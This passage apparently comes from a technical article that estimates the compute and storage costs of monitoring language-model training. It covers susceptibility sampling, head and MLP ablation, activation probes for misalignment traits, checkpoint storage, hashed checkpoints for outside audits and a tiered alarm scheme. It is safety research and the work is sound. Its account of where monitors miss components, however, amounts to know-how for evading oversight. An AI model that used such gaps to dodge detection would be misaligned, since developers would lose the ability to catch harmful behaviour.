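Susceptibilities link each component to the predictions it helps with. To compute them, Gordon and colleagues used 16 H200 graphics processors (GPUs) for each of the smaller Pythia models and 40 for each of the larger ones, which have 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each run took at most five days. They did not log exact GPU-hours, but a small model would have needed at most 1,920 and a large one at most 4,800.

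For comparison, training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. Training 1.4 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 1,750 GPU-hours if each GPU performed 400 trillion operations a second. Analysing one finished model could therefore have taken more GPU time than training it.

The published settings show where some of the cost comes from. For the smallest model, the researchers ran four separate chains of disturbed networks and took 100 draws from each, with 55 steps between draws and 16 text sequences per step:

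4 × 100 × 55 × 16 = 352,000 sequences

They needed more steps between draws for larger models. If each sequence has 1,024 tokens, which is an assumption, the sampling compares with a training run of 300 billion tokens as follows:

| Model | Sequences per estimate | Share of the training run | Share if repeated at 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 352,000 | 0.12% | 18% |
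| 70 million parameters | 1,280,000 | 0.44% | 67% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 1,024,000 | 0.35% | 54% |

These shares assume that one set of draws can be used for every component. Gordon and colleagues' definition keeps all the weights outside a component at their trained values, which suggests that each component needs its own draws. With 144 components and 154 checkpoints, even the smallest model's settings would then require about 27 times as much computation as the training run.

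Besides sampling, the researchers had to compute the loss on 780,000 predictions for each disturbed network, or 312 million losses for each set of 400 draws. If every prediction required its own pass over 1,024 tokens, this step alone would use about 35 per cent as much compute as the training run. If the predictions came from shared passages, so that one pass gave the loss at every position, it would use about 0.03 per cent. Engineering choices like this could affect the compute required as much as the size of the model does.

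Larger models don't necessarily increase the compute needed for sampling relative to training, because each step takes more compute in both. Longer training runs reduce it relative to training. But Gordon and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated susceptibilities at frontier scale, and the number of steps needed for good samples there is unknown.

### Ablation is much cheaper

Ablating a component requires only a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions without computing gradients. This uses about a third as much compute per token as training. Ji and colleagues used 128 strings of 128 tokens, or 16,384 tokens per ablation. Doing this for 144 components at 154 checkpoints takes about 363 million tokens of forward passes, or roughly 0.04 per cent of the compute for a 300-billion-token training run.

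The gain needs four such passes per component, so its overhead would be about 0.16 per cent. Counting constrained directions takes hundreds of times more compute than the ablation, because the researchers had to calculate how the gradient changes along 128 directions for each component, and each calculation takes at least as much compute as an ordinary gradient. The count also tracks the growth of circuit components much less well.

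A hypothetical frontier-scale run might train on 15 trillion tokens, with 10,000 heads and MLPs and 200 checkpoints. The last two rows use the sampling settings for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and exclude the compute needed to evaluate the losses.

| Measurement | Approximate cost as a share of the training run |
|---|---|
| Ablate every component on 16,384 tokens at every checkpoint | 0.07% |
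| Do the same on 50 kinds of text | 3.6% |
| Sample every component separately at every checkpoint | 14,000% |
| Sample 50 suspect components at five checkpoints each | 1.7% |

The compute needed to ablate every head and MLP looks manageable, even on a fairly wide range of text. But the 16,384 tokens in the first row are only about the length of a few magazine articles, so a test on them would probably miss a component that acts only on rare inputs. Ablating features would take more compute, since a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million of them would require 210 times as many ablations as the 10,000 components, and the autoencoder would also have to be trained.

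### Activation probes

Reading a trait direction from activations takes even less compute. If the model's vectors have 10,000 entries, projecting one of them onto seven directions takes about 140,000 operations. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token already performs about 2 trillion operations per token, roughly 14 million times as many. Most of the overhead would come from running the test prompts and from moving and storing activations. The monitor for emergent misalignment used 115 neutral prompts per checkpoint, and running that many would add a negligible amount of compute to a frontier run.

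A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with its accuracy on the untrained network. When Ji and colleagues trained a probe to read how deeply brackets were nested, it explained 86 per cent of the variation at step 0, before any training of the model. For the distance back to the most recent open bracket, the figure rose from 3 per cent at the start to 68 per cent by the end. A rise from the starting value is therefore better evidence that training has built something than high accuracy alone, which a probe can reach on an untrained network.

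Probes can also take little compute to run, but the compute figure doesn't include the work of catching false readings. Checking each direction against the model's behaviour takes far more work than reading it.

### Storing the checkpoints

A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so keeping 154 checkpoints would require 308 terabytes, a modest amount for a company that trains models of this size.

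Rollback and forked runs need the optimiser's running averages as well as the parameters, because those averages affect its next steps. Adam keeps two of these averages for every parameter, and developers often store a more precise copy of the parameters too. If each of these values takes four bytes, a checkpoint from which training can resume exactly takes about 14 terabytes, and 154 of them take about 2.2 petabytes. Developers could reduce this by keeping the full state at only some checkpoints, but they couldn't restart from the others.

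Developers could also record the measurements and delete the checkpoints. Ablation effects for 10,000 components on 50 kinds of text, at four bytes each, take up only 2 megabytes per checkpoint. But developers couldn't make new measurements on the deleted checkpoints. If a harmful behaviour appeared on a kind of text outside those 50, they couldn't find out when the component responsible began to grow. Keeping the parameters at roughly logarithmic intervals, and more often around any alarm, seems a reasonable compromise.

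### Who has the checkpoints

Outside researchers depend on open models such as Pythia and OLMo for checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are densest at the start of training, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then come every 1,000 steps. Several groups have analysed the same runs, so they can test one another's conclusions.

These records are a poor substitute for a frontier run. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 145 times the size of the largest Pythia model in the compression study. Pythia's checkpoints also cover only pretraining, so they can't show what happens in reinforcement learning.

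Developers of closed models can save any checkpoints they like, along with the training data and the optimiser's state. Outsiders generally have none of these. They can test how a released model behaves, but they can't ablate a head at step 50,000 or restart training from there. Even the compression study, which the UK AI Security Institute funded and partly carried out, used the public Pythia models.

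Outside researchers could check this kind of monitoring by writing the measurement code and choosing the test text, then having developers run the code on their own machines and return the results. This would avoid the security risks of releasing every checkpoint, but the researchers would still have to trust that the developers had used the right checkpoints. Developers could make this easier to verify by publishing a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint as they save it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor who later gets access to a checkpoint could confirm that nobody had swapped it.

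To be useful, a developer's own account of its monitoring would need similar detail: which signals it measured, how often, on what text, and what happened after each alarm. "We monitor internal activations" could mean either reading seven directions once from the finished model or running ablations at every checkpoint with thresholds fixed in advance.

### Spending the expensive tests where they matter

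Since the costs differ so much, it makes sense to take the cheap measurements throughout training and save the expensive ones for components that look suspicious. Developers could do this in three tiers:

1. *At every checkpoint*, read the trait directions, and ablate each head and MLP on a small, fixed set of texts. Include questions on which the training reward and the intended task disagree.
2. *After an alarm*, repeat the ablation on many more kinds of text, remove suspected backups together with the component, and build hybrid networks to see whether the component itself has changed.
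3. *If the concern remains*, work out the circuit, compute susceptibilities for the few components involved, and run forked training.

The middle tier matters because it can rule out false alarms before they reach the sampling stage. Sampling all 2,000 false alarms in the earlier example, at one checkpoint each, would take about 14 per cent as much compute as the 15-trillion-token run. If the middle tier's less compute-intensive tests ruled out nine in ten, sampling the rest would take about 1.4 per cent.

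Developers also need to limit their use of forked runs. Three copies with five random seeds each make 15 runs, and if each run continued for 1 per cent of the original training, together they would use another 15 per cent of the original compute. Developers could shorten the forks, or first try to reproduce the growth in a smaller model trained on the same data.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. If the detailed analysis takes five days during a 100-day run, the model will complete another 5 per cent of its training before the results arrive. An alarm has to come early enough to allow for that delay, or developers have to pause the run while they investigate. The first tier should therefore run automatically as each checkpoint arrives.

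In any tiered scheme, the later tests can't catch components that the first tier misses. If the first tier detects 60 per cent of harmful components, even perfect circuit analysis afterwards can't raise that figure. Developers could compensate a little by also running the second-tier tests on randomly chosen components. If they chose 50 of the 10,000 at each of 200 checkpoints, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of examining any particular component at least once. They might still examine it before it began to grow, or on the wrong kind of text. But the random checks would give them some idea of how often the first tier misses a component that the second would have flagged.
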